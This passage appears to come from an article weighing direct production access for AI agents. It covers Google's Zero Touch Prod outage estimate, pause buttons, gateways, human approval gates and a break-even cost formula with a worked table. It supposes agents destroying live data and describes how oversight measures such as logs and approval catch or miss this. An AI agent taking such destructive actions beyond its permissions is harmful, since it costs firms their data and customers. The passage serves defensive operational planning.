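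Recording emergency access helps protect production from human mistakes, because engineers are more careful when they expect to be questioned later. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest alerting the security team when someone acts alone, and tracking how often staff use emergency access when there is no emergency. There is little reason to expect a log to restrain an agent in the same way, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anybody reads it. It is safer to give emergency access to a person and let the agent advise. Google also gives its engineers a "red button" that immediately pauses everything its agents are doing in production.

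### Google's estimate of preventable outages

Google estimated that Zero Touch Prod, its rule against people changing production by hand, could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. Czapiński and Wolafka explain that Google set criteria for which outages the rule might affect, examined a statistically relevant number of post-mortems, and extrapolated to the rest. Their slides describe the 13% as a share of the outages "in scope", which may be a smaller group than all those Google evaluated. They also report that avoiding these outages was worth significantly more than the cost of adopting the rule.

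The figure covers trained engineers in 2019 at a company that already reviewed its code, and it counts a two-minute interruption the same as a lost database. The share of preventable outages could be much higher at a small firm whose agent runs with an administrator's login. The estimate also implies that the rule would have neither prevented about 87% of the outages nor made them less severe. Confining an agent to pull requests likewise doesn't stop faults that reach production through an approved release.

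Zero Touch Prod is also hard to apply to agents because it treats automation as the safe alternative to people. Czapiński and Wolafka admit that automation makes mistakes, but argue that a team has to correct each one only once, whereas people join and leave all the time. That is true of a script, but an agent built on a language model is less predictable, because correcting its instructions after one mistake doesn't guarantee that it won't make a similar one later. The argument does apply to the tools an agent uses. If the team changes a deletion tool so that it can't delete anything in production, the change covers every later session.

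Their arithmetic about scale applies better to agents. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage is just under 1.4% for a team of 14 and more than 75% for 1,400 engineers. If each agent session carried the same 0.1% chance, a company with one developer could face the large company's risk in under a year, because four sessions a day add up to 1,400 in that time.

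Google's estimate therefore supports removing raw access, in which any command goes straight to the server, but not keeping agents out of production entirely. Google now lets agents make production changes through a gateway.

### A break-even calculation

Direct access is worth having for a task when the time it saves is worth more than the damage it can be expected to cause:

*t* × *v* > *e* × (*D* + *u* × *L*).

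Here *t* is the number of hours saved compared with a pull request, and *v* is the value of an hour. The chance that the agent destroys live data during the task is *e*. *D* is the cost of interruption and restoration, *u* is the chance that restoration fails, and *L* is the cost of losing the data permanently. Dividing the value of the time saved by the expression in brackets gives the break-even chance, which is the highest value of *e* at which direct access is still worthwhile.

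The inputs below are illustrative. A small firm saves half an hour of a developer's time at $100 an hour. An interruption would cost it $2,000, and permanently losing its data would cost $300,000. Without backups, any loss is permanent, so *u* is 1. With tested backups, we assume one restoration in 20 fails.

A large firm loses $20,000 for every hour its service is down, so an agent that ends an outage half an hour sooner saves $10,000. Destroying the firm's database would cost $500,000 in interruption and repair. Losing the data permanently would cost $50 million, but the firm rehearses its recovery, and we assume that only one recovery attempt in 100 fails.

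| Case | Value of time saved | Expected cost of a destructive error | Break-even chance | Net result if *e* is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm, no backups | $50 | $302,000 | 1 in 6,040 | −$252 |
| Small firm, tested backups | $50 | $17,000 | 1 in 340 | +$33 |
| Large firm, during an outage | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | +$9,000 |
| Large firm, routine work | $50 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | −$950 |

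The small firm without backups would need an agent about 60 times as reliable as the one the large firm could accept during an outage. Backups close most of that gap, so any firm considering direct access should set them up first. The large firm's two rows differ only in what the time is worth, so it has good reason to let an agent act directly during an outage but confine the same agent when it is fixing a surname field.

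Nobody has measured *e* well enough to enter a real figure, and it depends heavily on what the credential permits. An agent that can only restart servers is very unlikely to destroy a database, so a narrow credential can make direct access worthwhile even if the model doesn't improve.

The table compares direct access with a pull request, but in an outage the realistic alternative is often a staged action. If the large firm's engineer is at a desk and takes two minutes to approve a command, the wait costs about $667. If *e* is 1 in 1,000, approval saves $1,000 multiplied by the share of destructive commands the engineer stops, so it is worthwhile only if that share is above two-thirds. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6%. If the engineer is asleep and needs 15 minutes, the wait costs $5,000, and approval wouldn't be worth it even if it stopped every mistake. In these circumstances,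 a fixed refusal to delete anything, like the one in AWS's agent, probably protects the firm better than a tired person does, without adding a delay.

A team should be more cautious than these sums suggest, for two reasons. The formula averages over many tasks, but a small firm that loses its only copy of its customers' records may not survive to collect the savings from the rest. The formula also omits leaks, so a team that lets its agent read personal data should add the chance of a leak multiplied by its cost, which tested backups don't reduce.
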